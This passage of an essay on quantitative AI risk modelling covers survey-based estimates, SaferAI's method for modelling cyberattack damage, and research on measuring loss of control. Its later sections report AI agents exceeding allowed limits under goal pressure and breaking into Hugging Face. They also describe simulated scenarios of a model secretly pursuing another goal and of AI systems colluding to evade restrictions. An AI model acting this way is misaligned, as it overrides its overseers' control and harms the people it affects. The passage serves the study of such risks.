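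The spread is informative, but 1.6% is the wrong number for most decisions. Suppose somebody thinks two theories are equally likely, one putting the risk at 50% and the other at 0.5%. The geometric mean is 5%, but the chance of catastrophe is about 25%, because there is an even chance that the more worrying theory is right. In Bates's method, the ordinary average of the results should stay close to 18.7% however widely the answers vary. Bates accepted that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. The essay does show that finding out which theory is right would be valuable, since the best policy may be very different under each.

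Picking each answer separately also separates answers that came from the same respondent. Suppose half the people answer 90% to two questions and the other half answer 10% to both. The average product is 25% if the computer mixes their answers and 41% if it keeps each person's answers together. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related like this.

On average, survey respondents gave a 62.5% chance that nobody would deliberately give an AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. Bates multiplied by this figure to exclude misuse, because the essay was about AI that escapes control. The other 37.5% covers people who want the harm, and an obedient tool could help them too. If the incentive figure fell from 97.2% to 20%, the calculated risk of losing control would fall to 3.8%, but that calculation doesn't estimate how much misuse would remain.

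### Attackers with AI

Newer models try to replace some of these judgements with measurements. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method from the non-profit SaferAI. They developed it mostly for cyberattacks, where it works roughly as follows:

1. Modellers choose scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack.
2. They divide the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.
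3. They estimate these four quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. They choose measurable signs of what AI can do, such as scores on a standard test.
5. Experts estimate how a given score would change each quantity.
6. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and calculates the spread of possible damage.

Autonomy can affect the four quantities, though it is not one of them. In a hypothetical case, 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack causes $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is 200 × 5 × 0.04 × $500,000 = $20 million a year.

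| AI available to the groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4% | $20 million |
| A tool that improves their plans | 5 | 6% | $30 million |
| An agent that also carries out attacks | 10 | 6% | $60 million |

The tool makes each attack better, while the agent also saves the criminals time, so they can attack more often. This allows a direct comparison of the two designs that includes the misuse Carlsmith excluded. But a modeller would need evidence of how much time agents save, which test scores alone don't provide.

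SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method in nine detailed models of cyberattacks. People can check these models against events, which they could not do with Salamon's 7% risk. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and no increase appears in the yearly figures, people can look for the mistake.

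The method fits less well when nobody ordered the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not working for a criminal group, so counting attackers would be an odd place to start. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing frameworks for cyber risk do not account for AI systems that act as attackers. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, but have tested it much less on such cases.

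### Measuring loss of control

Other researchers measure how often agents go beyond what people have allowed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists autonomous action and planning among the abilities that matter for this risk, and recommends studying propensities, meaning how often systems use such abilities against their developers' wishes. Researchers therefore now measure autonomy, though they don't all measure the same aspect of it.

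The experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) are especially relevant to tools. The researchers gave agents jobs such as restoring a cloud service or managing access to accounts. In the most dangerous setting, the agents were under strong pressure to reach their goal, the constraints on them were weak, and they were able to carry out an unsafe action. Each model did ten kinds of job five times, for 250 runs in all. Many runs ended in loss of control, but the violations disappeared when the researchers restored the constraints. Neither pressure nor a dangerous ability was enough by itself to cause violations.

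This supports Barrett and Baum's treating containment as a separate condition. It also suggests that developers could get some of the safety of a tool by removing particular actions from an agent. But the absence of violations is limited evidence, because even 250 safe runs in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. Murray and colleagues mention that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

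A measured rate can also be hard to interpret. Benchmarks usually report the share of runs that go wrong within a fixed number of steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) warns that this rate doesn't show how dangerous each attempt is. Suppose one agent tries 40 times per run to get past a barrier that stops 99% of attempts, while another tries four times against a barrier that stops 90%. They get nearly the same score, 33% and 34%, even though the first needs better training and the second needs a better barrier.

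*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a score can predict failures. Researchers compared each model's score with its failure rate in simulated scenarios, including ones where a model secretly pursues another goal or several AI systems cooperate to get around restrictions. They used simulations because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. So a score that predicts these failures well would not give the probability of a catastrophe outside the laboratory.

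### What people still have to guess

There is no agreed way to combine these measurements into an overall risk. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what it should mean. Engineers can usually list in advance how a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has thought of. Most work on catastrophic AI risk still describes scenarios without giving them probabilities.

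The later models have improved on the early estimates by showing where people disagree. In Bates's survey, the answers of the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts imply a 29.6% risk, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The experts' average probability that a misbehaving AGI would become powerful enough to disempower humanity was 75.9%, and the whole group's was 57.0%. Using the experts' average for that question alone raises the group's result to 24.9%, which explains a little over half the gap, although Bates attributed nearly all of it to that question. Tallinn and Karnofsky could not have made such a comparison because they never gave figures for the separate steps.

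Evidence has replaced guesswork for some of the inputs but not others:

| Input | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Whether people want AI agents | Sales and use of agents |
| How often agents break limits | Tests and reported incidents |
| How much AI helps attackers | Test scores, which experts convert into estimates of harm |
| Whether people can make much more capable agents safe | Mostly judgement |
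| Whether a serious failure would grow until people lost control for good | Judgement |
| Whether that would be a catastrophe | A judgement about values |

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely publicised failure. Experts questioned soon after the attack on Hugging Face might easily do this. Because few people know enough about both AI and the danger in question, Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. This makes estimates cheaper to produce but doesn't provide the missing evidence.

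Modellers can rely less on expert judgement when they can test an agent repeatedly. Suppose an expert expects an agent to break a rule in 2% of runs, and is about as confident as if she had seen it happen twice in 100 runs. If the agent then breaks the rule in 10 of 250 new runs, the combined estimate is 12 out of 350, or 3.4%, and it depends more on the tests than on her initial belief. There are no such runs for the permanent loss of human control, so that estimate still depends entirely on what the expert believed at the start.

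A fair comparison of tools and agents would have to model every important way each could lead to the same disaster. Both could be misused or give bad advice that people follow. A tool's owners could also turn it into an agent, and an agent could take harmful actions that nobody requested. SaferAI's method comes closest for cyberattacks, because it measures the damage whatever the AI's design. Carlsmith's is more useful for the largest disasters, but it leaves out most of what could go wrong with a tool.
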